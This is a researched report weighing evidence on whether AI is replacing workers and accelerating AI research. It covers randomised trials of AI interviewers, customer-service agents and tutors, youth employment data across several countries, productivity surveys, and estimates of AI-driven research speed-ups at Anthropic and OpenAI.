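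Surveys avoid the recruitment problem but rely on people's own judgement. Respondents to a May 2026 survey by METR (2026) thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. They may be overestimating, as the developers in the first trial did. Epoch AI also points out that people with AI take on work they would otherwise never have done. Counting all the hours that work would have taken by hand exaggerates the gain.

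### An AI that interviewed job applicants

The largest replacement experiment took place at a recruitment firm in the Philippines. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) randomly assigned 67,056 applications for entry-level customer-service jobs to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. The agent followed the same interview guide as the recruiters, which covered at most 14 topics, and could ask its own follow-up questions. A human recruiter then reviewed each applicant's interview and standardised test and decided whether to make an offer.

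Of the applicants assigned to the AI, 9.73% received an offer, compared with 8.70% of those assigned to a person. The applicants assigned to the AI were also 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to stay for at least a month. Most of the firm's recruiters had expected the AI to do no better than people. When applicants could choose, 78% chose the AI.

More offers wouldn't prove the AI interviewed better, because recruiters knew who had conducted each interview and might have been more lenient toward applicants the AI had interviewed. But among people who accepted an offer, those the AI had interviewed were about 6% more likely to be employed a month after starting, so the extra hires don't seem to have been worse. In a 2026 revision, Jabarian and Henkel add that the people hired were no less productive. The revision attributes the improvement to more consistent interviews,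 which made applicants easier to compare. Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at the firm after the study ended.

This is good evidence that AI can replace people at one skilled task, though with some failures. About 5% of applicants ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to an AI, and another 7% of interviews had technical problems.

Recruiters still had to review the interviews, however, and their reviews became a bottleneck. Among people hired after remote interviews, the median time from interview to offer was 6.7 days when the AI conducted the interview, compared with 2.6 days when a recruiter did. The whole process took a median of 22 days instead of 19, though chance could explain that difference. Recruiters already know much of what was said in an interview they conducted themselves, but they have to start from the recording when they review one conducted by the AI.

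The AI isn't necessarily cheaper, either. Jabarian and Henkel estimate that a human interview costs about $2.48 at Philippine wages and an AI interview between $1.30 and $3.03, plus $10,000 to set up the system. The firm would recover the setup cost after about 8,500 interviews at the lowest AI price, but never at the highest. In the firm's high-wage markets, where a human interview costs $6.37, it would recover the setup cost at any price in that range.

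### Agents that answered customers

Alibaba went further in August 2024 by letting an AI agent talk to customers directly. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 647 workers on its shopping site Taobao. One group handled every chat themselves. The other handed standard problems to the agent, supervised it, and handled everything else themselves.

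Only 5.8% of chats were standard enough for the agent. Of the chats it handled, it finished 35% without a person taking over. At those rates, it could complete about 2% of all chats alone. The table compares the chats it handled with similar ones that people handled from start to finish.

| What happened | Share of the agent's chats | Duration | Rating out of 5 | Customers who came back within a week |
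|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent finished alone | 35.0% | 64.6% shorter | 0.86 lower | No clear difference |
| Software passed on a problem the agent couldn't solve | 44.1% | 19.1% longer | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Software passed on a frustrated customer | 8.6% | 40.8% longer | 0.93 lower | 6 points more |
| The supervisor took over unprompted | 12.3% | 9.5% longer | 0.52 lower | 3.2 points fewer, on weak evidence |

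These comparisons are less reliable than the trial's overall results, because Wang and colleagues had to match chats by their characteristics instead of comparing randomly assigned groups. The chats that the agent finished alone may have been easier in ways the matching did not account for.

When the AI agent finished a chat alone, it seems to have solved problems about as often as people did, but customers liked it less. People could rescue a chat that was too hard for the agent, though this took extra time. They were much worse at rescuing one after the customer had become angry, partly because they put in less effort, so a firm can't assume that a human supervisor will catch the AI's mistakes.

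Workers who had the agent also got slightly better ratings on the chats they still handled themselves, probably because they had more attention to spare. Across all chats, average duration fell by 3.2%, with no clear change in quality. Lauren Lu, one of the researchers, says in Tuck School of Business' *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle* that firms are still far from completely automating customer service.

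Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms*, found AI callers substantially less effective than human ones at persuading people to pay their debts. Having people take over after six days closed much of the gap. Even so, a year later, borrowers whom the AI had called first had repaid 1% less of the original late payment and were more likely to miss later ones. The AI callers are old, since a draft of the study, *Better than Human*, reported the main result in February 2024.

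### Tutors, teachers and students

Tutoring is one of the few kinds of work where researchers have compared AI that does nearly the whole job with people who do it. *StudentBench* (2026) randomly assigned students preparing for the GRE, a graduate school admissions exam, to an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutor. The AI decided what to teach, planned the lessons, taught by text and wrote the practice problems. Students learned about as much from the AI as from a human tutor. GRE tutoring is a favourable case for AI because the exam has a fixed format and plenty of published preparation material.

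Trials in schools and universities have had less consistent results, and much of the difference may come from how people used the tutors. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a trial with 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classrooms in Sierra Leone. Teachers in half of the classrooms used the Gemini tutor in half of their lessons for eight weeks. Scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. The estimate is imprecise, since its p-value of 0.029 implies a 95% interval from roughly 0.03 to 0.49.

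*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools. Students who were behind in mathematics practised with Khan Academy's online lessons and could ask its AI tutor, Khanmigo, for help. Scores rose by only 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about as much as in studies of Khan Academy without AI. Most students rarely used the tutor. Oreopoulos told the education news site Chalkbeat that the tutor works well for keen students, but most don't use it that way. LA School Report describes another AI tutoring programme in which students averaged two to five minutes a week instead of the planned two half-hour sessions.

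*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports that AI also improved learning in a trial of 7,200 university students in 55 science and engineering classes. The instructors designed AI tools for their own classes and could change them in response to feedback.

Teachers had a large part in using the AI in the Sierra Leone and 19-university trials, which found gains, while in Tennessee its use was mostly up to the students. But the three trials also differed in the students, the subjects and the teaching the AI was compared with. To isolate the teacher's role, researchers would have to give every class the same tutor and randomly choose which teachers build lessons around it. If the role matters as much as it seems to, an AI could explain fractions as well as a person and still not replace a teacher, because someone has to get the students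 to work.

### Routine and unfamiliar work

Most of the measured gains were in routine work. Alibaba's agent received only standard problems, and the AI interviewer followed a guide. The customer-support assistant helped most with problems that were new to the worker but had probably come up in the past company conversations it learned from.

AI help was less reliable in unusual cases. *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, describes a year-long randomised trial with 138 customer-service agents in which AI suggestions improved some chats but sometimes backfired. Wang and colleagues note that the suggestions did badly when the customer had already been let down once.

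This pattern is only weak evidence that AI needs more human-like generality before it can take over whole jobs. Companies usually remove the unfamiliar work before the AI can attempt it, so most experiments don't measure how well AI would handle that work. The 2023 experiment with consultants included a task outside the AI's abilities, but only because the researchers designed it that way. A better test would give an agent a random sample of all incoming work, with a person ready to step in. *Boundaries of Generative AI Capabilities in Multi-tasking Environments* (Wu and Zhu, 2026) describes registered trials that compare AI with human workers on single tasks and on bundles of tasks. These trials should show whether AI's success on single tasks carries over to something more like a job.

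### Reorganisation, employment and newer models

Experiments usually change one step of a firm's work and keep the rest the same, so they can miss later gains. The recruitment firm, for example, could move staff from interviewing to reviewing, which might clear the queue the AI created.

Reorganisation can also reveal costs that don't show up when only a few people use AI. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, cites data on 22,000 developers up to May 2026. Individual developers were still producing more, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change had grown several times faster than output. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) follows a software company that in June 2025 gave its engineers a year to double the number of code changes they merged, and identifies human review as the limit. Neither source has a randomly chosen comparison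 group, so other changes at these companies may explain part of the results.

These experiments also can't measure the effect on total employment. If support workers resolve 14% more issues per hour, a company needs about 12% fewer hours for the same number of issues. It might cut jobs, or it might answer customers it used to ignore. Competitors could also lose business and cut jobs, and the experiment would not measure those losses. Payroll records can track employment across whole occupations, but they make it harder to isolate AI as the cause.

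Finally, the models are out of date by the time the results appear. In May 2026, Wang and colleagues published results for an agent from August 2024, and the AI interviewer dates from spring 2025. Even the Sierra Leone trial finished collecting data in December 2025, according to the AEA RCT Registry. Since then, AI has become able to complete much longer software tasks. Failures caused by weak models, such as Alibaba's many unsolved standard problems, may therefore be much rarer now, but better models won't necessarily speed up human review or stop students from ignoring their tutor.

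## Employment, hiring and usage records

Payroll and tax records cover whole occupations, but AI doesn't affect occupations at random, so researchers have to rule out other explanations for any change in employment.

### How researchers measure exposure

Researchers usually begin by scoring each occupation's exposure to AI. They list its tasks and have people or a language model judge how much AI could speed up or take over each one. Bookkeepers score high and construction workers low. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* describes how several prominent studies combine these scores with employment records to see whether exposed occupations have fared differently.

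Suppose that after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, employment falls by 5% in occupations exposed to AI and grows by 3% in the rest. The 8-percentage-point difference measures the effect of AI only if employment in the two groups would have grown at the same rate without it. A high exposure score doesn't show whether AI will replace people or help them.

Several other things changed at about the same time. American interest rates began rising in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out, and Fortune reports that Google economists blamed the increase for the fall in young people's employment. Technology firms were cutting back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. Remote work may have made it easier to outsource junior jobs and harder to train beginners. The OECD's *Young people, labour markets and AI* (2026) notes that young people's job prospects began to worsen before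 the rise of language models.

### A gap among young American workers

The most detailed American evidence comes from ADP, which handles payroll for firms with more than 26 million workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) track a fixed set of these firms from January 2021 to June 2026. Together, the tracked firms employ between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers.

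Brynjolfsson and colleagues divide occupations into five groups by exposure to AI. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed groups is therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as it did in the others (89% of its old level instead of 110%). Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

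Even so, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, a summary by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, reports no sign of job losses across the whole economy. Total employment at these firms rose by about 6%, and even the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4%. The gap for young workers is compatible with this growth because workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, and only 57% of them worked in the two most exposed groups. The jobs missing among young workers therefore amount to roughly 1% of all employment in the sample.

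The headline figure has risen with each version of the study:

| Version | Data up to | Gap | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, August 2025 | July 2025 | 13% | Regression that allows for changes affecting a whole firm |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues, November 2025 | September 2025 | 16% | The same |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues, August 2026 | June 2026 | 19% | Simple comparison of growth rates |

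These figures exaggerate the increase because the method changed. The simple comparison gives 15% for July 2025, so the gap grew by four percentage points, not six, in eleven months. Brynjolfsson and colleagues prefer the simple comparison because it needs no modelling choices. They acknowledge that the regression results became more sensitive to those choices after they improved their data processing, which is a reason to be less confident in the earlier figures.

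This gap has opened mostly because firms are hiring fewer young people. Young workers in exposed jobs are leaving or losing their jobs less often than before, and that rate has fallen at least as much as in other jobs. Base pay in exposed jobs has barely changed relative to pay in less exposed jobs, although the data exclude bonuses and share awards.

### Testing the other explanations

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also compare the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, this time using firms present in the data since 2018. The table shows how much more slowly employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew in the most exposed fifth. The intervals are calculated from the study's standard errors.

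| What the comparison allows for | Gap in growth | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18 points | 11 to 25 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 points | 10 to 26 |
| Remote work | 15 points | 6 to 24 |
| Share of workers with degrees | 9 points | −1 to 19 |
| All three | 8 points | −3 to 19 |

Interest rates make almost no difference, partly because the jobs most sensitive to them, such as construction, tend to have low AI exposure. Over-hiring by technology firms doesn't explain much either, since leaving out computer occupations hardly changes the estimate and leaving out technology firms reduces it only slightly. The gap also appears in occupations that people can't do from home, so outsourcing can't be the whole explanation.

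Education is harder to rule out as an explanation. Adjusting for it halves the gap, and the remainder could be due to chance. If the pandemic left recent graduates less prepared for work, the adjusted figure is the better estimate. But the adjustment may also remove part of AI's own effect, because AI is good at the written, standardised knowledge that universities teach. The gap also appears in occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees, which suggests that education is not the only cause.

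The pandemic also complicates the timing. Exposed occupations gained about 13 points on the least exposed in 2020 and had lost that advantage by late 2022. They then fell another 17 or 18 points over the next three and a half years, which a return to normal wouldn't explain. This suggests a lasting change in demand for young workers, though not necessarily one caused by AI.

The largest remaining doubt is whether ADP's firms are typical, since they are larger than average and employ more people in exposed occupations. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13 points in the ADP data but only 2 points in a national household survey, with an interval that includes zero. The results from the two sources are close in professional, information and financial services, where both gaps exceed 20 points, and differ mainly in education, health care and public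 administration. The 19% figure is therefore more believable for office work at large firms than for the whole economy.

### Whether people use AI to replace or assist

Exposure scores describe what AI could do, so researchers also use records of what people ask it to do. The Anthropic Economic Index links conversations with the company's Claude models to particular tasks. It classifies each conversation as "automative" if Claude does the task for the person, "augmentative" if the two work on it together, or neither.

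When Brynjolfsson and colleagues analyzed automation and augmentation together, only automation was associated with lower employment of young workers. In occupations one standard deviation higher on automation, employment grew about 10 percentage points less at ages 22 to 25, while the gap was less than 1 point at ages 41 to 49. Augmentation had no clear association with young workers' employment, but was associated with about 2 points more growth at ages 41 to 49. Results for automation were similar with later releases of the index, which cover use through companies' own software as well as chat.

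This is better evidence of replacement than exposure alone, because interest rates wouldn't obviously affect the automated occupations most. But Claude does the classifying, and it classifies conversations rather than jobs. Causation could also be reversed. If a firm stops hiring juniors for another reason, the remaining staff may hand more of the junior work to AI.

The decline is also sharpest in the states where people use Claude most relative to the size of the workforce. In those states, it is about 19% for young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Those states may differ in other ways, such as having more technology firms.

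Another study measures exposure by observed AI use. According to IO+'s *AI's real labor impact*, it found no systematic rise in unemployment among highly exposed workers since late 2022, but some signs of slower hiring of people aged 22 to 25. IO+ also reports that official job forecasts to 2034 are lower for occupations with more AI use, and concludes that AI is already suppressing growth. That doesn't follow, because a forecast can't be evidence of what AI has already done.

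The pattern by age bears on the dispute over human-like generality. Young workers did worst in occupations that depend on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures. Employment of experienced workers grew faster in occupations that depend on knowledge gained through practice. This is what one would expect if AI has learned most of what people write down but can't learn on the job. However, only the result for practical knowledge remains once the calculation allows for education.

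### Denmark, France and other countries

The strongest evidence against large effects comes from Denmark. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 highly exposed occupations to official monthly job records up to December 2024. Most employers in these occupations had introduced chatbots in some way, and workers said they were more productive. Yet *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* finds no effect on earnings or hours, for either workers or workplaces, and rules out effects larger than 2% two years after ChatGPT's release. An earlier version, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, found the same for heavy users and for people early in their careers. Employers did reorganise tasks and add new ones, such as producing content with AI.

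The French evidence looks more like the American data. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues examined more than 1,500 occupations in *Generative AI*, an October 2026 study for the Banque de France. Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026) reports that since November 2022, hiring of 21- to 29-year-olds on permanent contracts has fallen by 28.3% in the most exposed occupations and 7.5% in the least exposed. The gap is much smaller for older workers. But fewer contracts are ending too, and the Banque de France found no significant difference in total employment between firms that use AI intensively and other firms.

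| Country | Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Payroll data to June 2026 | Employment at ages 22 to 25 is 19% lower than if exposed jobs had kept pace |
| France | Permanent contracts since late 2022 | Hiring at ages 21 to 29 fell 21 points more in the most exposed jobs |
| Sweden | Records of the whole workforce to June 2025 | Employment at ages 22 to 25 fell 6.5% relative to less exposed jobs at the same employer |
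| Denmark | Surveys and job records to December 2024 | No effect on earnings or hours above 2% |
| Norway | Three methods of comparing workers | No evidence that AI hits young workers especially hard |
| Canada | Youth hiring | Little evidence that AI caused the decline |

The Swedish figure comes from AlphaGalileo's *Generative AI is making it harder for young people*. Örebro University, where one of the researchers works, says that employment of older workers in these fields is rising and attributes the overall fall in job advertisements mainly to a weak economy. Norway is a useful comparison because 35% of its workers used generative AI at work in 2025, the highest share in Europe, according to Norwegian SciTech News' *AI is not displacing young job seekers yet* (2026).

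In Canada, employment grew in occupations both more and less exposed to AI between late 2022 and the end of 2025. A later Statistics Canada study, reported in MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*, found that youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure. In the French data, hiring fell even in the least exposed occupations. A general slowdown could therefore explain most of the Canadian decline and part of the French one.

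### How the findings fit together

Much of the apparent conflict comes from measuring hiring in some cases and total employment in others. A firm that hires 30 young people a year and loses 30 has a stable workforce. If it hires 22 and loses 22, its workforce stays the same size even though hiring has fallen by more than a quarter. Graduates looking for their first job then find fewer openings, though people already in work may notice no change.

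The studies also cover different periods. The Danish records end in December 2024, when firms mostly had chatbots rather than agents that could carry out long tasks. The American household survey also shows only a small gap over those two years, so Denmark may not have been unusual. Some of the American decline came later, and Danish records for 2025 and 2026 might show a decline too.

This doesn't fully explain the differences between the studies. The Danish study covered whole workplaces, so it should have picked up a large fall in hiring at the ones that adopted chatbots. The ADP firms already had a 13-point gap in the same period. Norway and Sweden are also similar enough that differences in method probably explain part of the difference in their results. The most likely reading is that AI has reduced junior hiring in some kinds of office work by an uncertain amount. None of these records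 shows it replacing experienced professionals in large numbers.

### Firms that adopted AI

Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) come closer to showing whether the firms using AI are the ones hiring less, which comparing occupations can't do. They use data on 62 million American workers at 285,000 firms, and count a firm as an adopter once it advertises for staff to integrate generative AI into its work. Adopters' junior employment then falls sharply relative to that of other firms, while their senior employment hardly changes. Slower hiring is the main cause of the fall, as in the payroll data.

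However, firms choose whether to adopt AI, and those already reorganising to employ fewer juniors may be more likely to adopt it. Job advertisements also miss firms that just give their staff AI subscriptions. Linking payrolls to AI spending would be better, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues couldn't because ADP's data don't identify the firms.

Freelance work should show replacement sooner than payrolls do, because a client who switches to AI can stop posting jobs without dismissing anyone, paying redundancy or waiting for someone to leave. ADP's analysis covers employees, so a translator or illustrator who loses half of their clients wouldn't appear in it. Project-by-project data on firms' spending on both freelancers and AI would be particularly informative.

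Announcements of job cuts are a poor substitute for employment records. The French Treasury (DG Trésor) warns in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) that firms sometimes use AI as a cover for redundancies they are making for other reasons. For example, a company that has lost customers may prefer to tell investors that it is becoming more efficient.

Cases where a firm replaces people and then hires them back are more revealing. Il Sole 24 Ore reports that the head of Klarna, a Swedish payments company, admitted to going too far in using technology to cut customer-service jobs and began rehiring people. Slow adoption can't explain this, since the firm had already made the change. More likely, the AI couldn't do part of the job well enough, as in Alibaba's trial, where its agent needed help with most of the chats it handled. But Klarna is one company using earlier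 models, and a firm with better AI might not have to rehire.

Il Sole 24 Ore also cites an S&P Global finding that 42% of companies had abandoned most of their generative AI pilot projects, up from 17% a year earlier. This figure is harder to interpret because a company might drop a pilot when the AI makes too many mistakes, when nobody connects it to the right files, or when the person in charge leaves.

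### Productivity and investment

AI can raise GDP before it makes anyone more productive. If a company spends $10 billion on a data centre, including $6 billion on imported chips, building it adds about $4 billion to GDP, even if nobody ever finds a good use for the AI. Whether automation is transforming the economy depends on whether firms then use the computing power to produce more with the same workers.

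The French statistics office, Insee (2026), treats AI investment as a source of demand and productivity as a separate effect that may follow as AI spreads. It also warns that a sharp market correction would have a major effect on American economic activity. Neither a boom in AI investment nor a market crash would therefore show whether AI can replace workers.

Signs of productivity gains are clearer in programming. Insee found that employment in computer programming had declined over the previous two years in both the United States and France, while the value the industry produced kept rising. The decline mostly affected young people entering the industry. Successful automation would produce this pattern, and programming is where AI's abilities are strongest. But firms that had hired too many programmers during the pandemic could also have cut staff without losing output, so it's unclear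 how much of the gain came from AI.

Carollo and colleagues at the Federal Reserve judged in 2026 that AI's effect on productivity across the whole economy looked small. Surveys suggest this is because most firms have not yet seen gains from it. Genre and Parpais (2026) report on about 7,000 French firms that the Banque de France surveyed between February and April. Among those with at least 20 employees, 67% used generative AI, but only 31% of these users, or about 21% of all firms that size, had already seen productivity gains.

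If those firms accounted for 21% of output and each became 5% more productive, total productivity would rise by about 1%. Over three years, that would add roughly a third of a percentage point to annual growth, which is hard to detect when growth varies by more than that from year to year.

### Slow adoption or missing abilities

The lack of a large aggregate effect is only weak evidence against the view that automating key tasks is enough for transformative AI, because few firms have given AI much of their work and most of these records end before the strongest current models were released. The records are stronger evidence against the narrower claim that the chatbots of 2023 and 2024 could transform office work without further improvement. Danish employers adopted those chatbots widely, and earnings and hours barely changed.

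Widespread use also doesn't mean that firms have handed jobs over to AI. Liang (2026) reports in *How AI is changing the workplace*, a student newspaper article, that 35.9% of workers in Canada used generative AI at work in the year to March 2026, and 65.6% did in professional, scientific and technical services. Someone who asks a chatbot to improve an email counts as a user, as does someone who has an agent do most of their work.

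When Genre and Parpais asked French firms what kept them from using AI more, 38% said the main obstacle was a lack of use cases. This may be a sign that AI lacks some abilities, since uses should be easy to find if it could already take over whole jobs. But managers may also be unaware of what the latest models can do, or may be looking for uses that fit their existing way of working. The firms expect larger productivity gains over the next three years, and a moderately negative effect on employment.

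Some future observations would help to separate the two explanations:

| Where to look | If AI lacks necessary abilities | If firms are slow to adopt it |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that have used AI intensively for years | Gains level off until a better model arrives | Gains keep growing as firms reorganise, even with the same model |
| New firms that organise their work around AI | They need nearly as many experienced staff as their rivals | They produce as much with far fewer people and take customers from older firms |
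| Freelance projects that AI seems able to do | Clients try AI, then go back to freelancers | Orders fall long before firms reduce their own staff |
| Experienced workers | Their employment holds up even at heavy users of AI | Their employment falls first at heavy users, then elsewhere |

New firms probably offer the best evidence of how much work AI can automate, because they have no old processes to change and no existing staff to dismiss. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite early evidence that start-ups built around AI have smaller, more technical and more senior workforces. The smaller teams suggest that older firms could automate more than they do, while the shift towards senior staff suggests that experience is still hard to replace. The ADP data include few firms with fewer than ten employees, so if work is moving to small start-ups, such payroll records may miss much of it.

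## Evidence from inside AI companies and from tests of AI research

If automating key tasks can speed up AI progress, the effect should appear inside AI companies well before it appears in payroll records. Anthropic and OpenAI have published figures on how their staff use AI, and outside researchers have tested how well AI does research by itself.

### Company figures on automated research

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures quantity rather than quality.

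In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 of its research staff how much more they produced with its Mythos Preview model than they would have without AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a low-confidence guess of about 1.55 times. METR (2026) considered an earlier Anthropic staff survey to be weak evidence, partly because the sample was small and people answer such questions unreliably. People may also confuse speed with value. Respondents to METR's own survey in May 2026 thought AI had tripled their speed but increased the value of their work only 1.4 to 2 times.

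Figures on delegation are more useful for judging whether AI can replace researchers. In an earlier survey by Anthropic, employees used Claude in 60% of their work, but most said they could fully delegate no more than 20% of it. Chan and colleagues cite a September 2026 publication by Favaro and Wright of Anthropic, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which reported that the share of research and development AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March to 26% in August.

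If that 26% took no human time and nothing else changed, the same staff could do about 1.35 times as much work. The trend matters more, but two data points aren't enough to determine it. If the share kept rising by five percentage points a month, it would reach about 50% in January 2027. If the odds kept multiplying at the same rate, it would reach about 92% by then. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027.

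OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had built an automated "research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human work. An hour of agent time isn't equivalent to an hour of human time, so this doesn't mean that agents did three-quarters of the research. The number of experiments per researcher was also at its highest since January 2025, but researchers had more computing power as well.

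People still provided most of the direction. Very little of what OpenAI's agents wrote was high-level planning. A person had to intervene at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully.

### What eight times as much code is worth

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated how much more research Anthropic's extra code represents, though some colleagues disagree with the assumptions. In the simplest version,

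research output = C^β × N^(1−β),

where C is the amount of code, N is everything else researchers do, such as thinking and discussing results, and β is the share of their time that went on coding before AI. If β is 0.5 and N stays the same, eight times as much code gives √8, or about 2.8 times as much research.

This estimate hardly changes with σ, which here measures how easily code can substitute for other research work. If σ is low, extra code adds little, so researchers spend more time on other work. With less time for coding, they could have written eight times as much code only if AI had made coding enormously faster.

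| σ | Coding speed-up needed | Share of time now spent coding | Research output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 times | 3.5% | 2.6 times |
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.8 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.9 times |

Kwa finds the top row implausible and concludes that σ is at least 0.5. If that held for research tasks in general, weak links would limit output much less than they would at 0.3. But AI may also write longer code for the same job. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote roughly 1.8 times as much code per task when they could use AI. If the same is true at Anthropic, useful code has risen only 4.4-fold. A σ of 0.3 would then require a coding speed-up of about 20 times, with 11% of time spent coding, which is much more plausible.

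Kwa's central estimate is that coding agents let Anthropic's researchers produce about 2.5 times as much. AI progress speeds up by less because it also depends on chips. Kwa quotes a rough formula from Greenblatt that raises researchers' output to the power 0.55 and compute to the power 0.45. With the same chips, 2.8 times the research output would make progress only about 1.8 times as fast.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

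The best outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent more than eleven weeks on the assessment, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They estimate that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

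The evidence METR could publish centres on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, where scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other analyses of the scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The 1.9 figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI caused about 80% of it. If so, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI's help, so AI multiplies its pace by about 1.7. This is close to the 1.8 from Kwa's simplest model, but both figures are rough enough that the agreement could be a coincidence.

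Readers can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a document published in August, Anthropic said that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version gave a central estimate of a speed-up just below two times and called a figure above two plausible. Greenblatt, an outsider, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to Mowshowitz.

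METR also found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". So AI has probably sped up AI research considerably while still lacking some of the abilities needed to do it alone. This supports the view that automating some key tasks has large effects. It is weaker evidence about transformation, since the tasks in the index are well specified and METR is unsure how closely the index tracks ability at other work.

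### If people keep 5% of the work

Anthropic argues that progress would compound even if Claude never learned to choose good research directions. Ideas as important as the transformer arrive years apart, and most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again, which Claude already does well. If choosing directions is less than a tenth of the work and Claude does the rest, each researcher can direct far more work.

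Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that Anthropic itself mentions, gives a simple test of this argument. If people keep a share h of the work and AI does the rest a times as fast, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

1 / (h + (1−h)/a).

| Share of work that people keep | AI does the rest 10 times as fast | 100 times as fast | Instantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.3 times | 9.2 times | 10 times |
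| 5% | 6.9 times | 17 times | 20 times |
| 1% | 9.2 times | 50 times | 100 times |

If people keep 5% of the work, research can therefore become at most 20 times as fast. At that limit, a year's progress would take less than three weeks, but the speedup wouldn't compound indefinitely. If each new model doubled the speed of AI's part of the work, the first doubling would make research 1.9 times as fast, while the tenth would add less than 2%. For the acceleration to continue, the human share would have to keep shrinking. But the work left to people is mostly judgement, and the argument's premise is that AI never acquires it.

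Anthropic also imagines 100 people doing the work of 10,000 or 100,000 while still setting directions and judging results. By Amdahl's law, they could do at most 1% of the work themselves in the first case and 0.1% in the second.

The human share of the work could also grow as AI produces more. Suppose a project used to take 100 hours, including 5 hours of choosing directions. If people still choose the directions and now spend another 10 hours reviewing the AI's work, the maximum speedup falls from 20 times to 6.7 times. Anthropic reports that code review has already become a bottleneck, and that its staff have far more new ideas and tools than they can pursue.

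A limited supply of chips reduces the gain further. By Greenblatt's formula, making researchers 20 times as productive without adding computing power speeds up progress only about fivefold. Poor judgement also does more harm when chips are scarce. Suppose one in five of an experienced researcher's ideas works, but only one in twenty of an AI's. If experiments need very little computing power, the AI can compensate by trying four times as many ideas. If every chip is already in use, letting the AI choose the experiments instead would cut the number of successes by three-quarters.

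However, Amdahl's law assumes a fixed mix of research tasks. When experiments need few resources, a team can test ten ideas instead of spending a week debating which is best. If humans kept 5% of the work and the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) were 0.5 instead of zero, research could speed up 400-fold, before accounting for the limit from chips.

Anthropic therefore makes a good case that AI without research judgement could speed up AI progress several times over. It doesn't show that the speedup would keep compounding. People also still do far more than 5% of the work.

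### Agents with a score to improve

AI does best in tests where someone else has set the goal and a computer can measure progress towards it. Anthropic asks each new Claude model to speed up code that trains a small AI model as much as possible. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to achieve a speed-up of 4 times. The size of the speed-up depends on how inefficient the original code was, so the latest result doesn't mean that Claude could make real training 52 times as fast.

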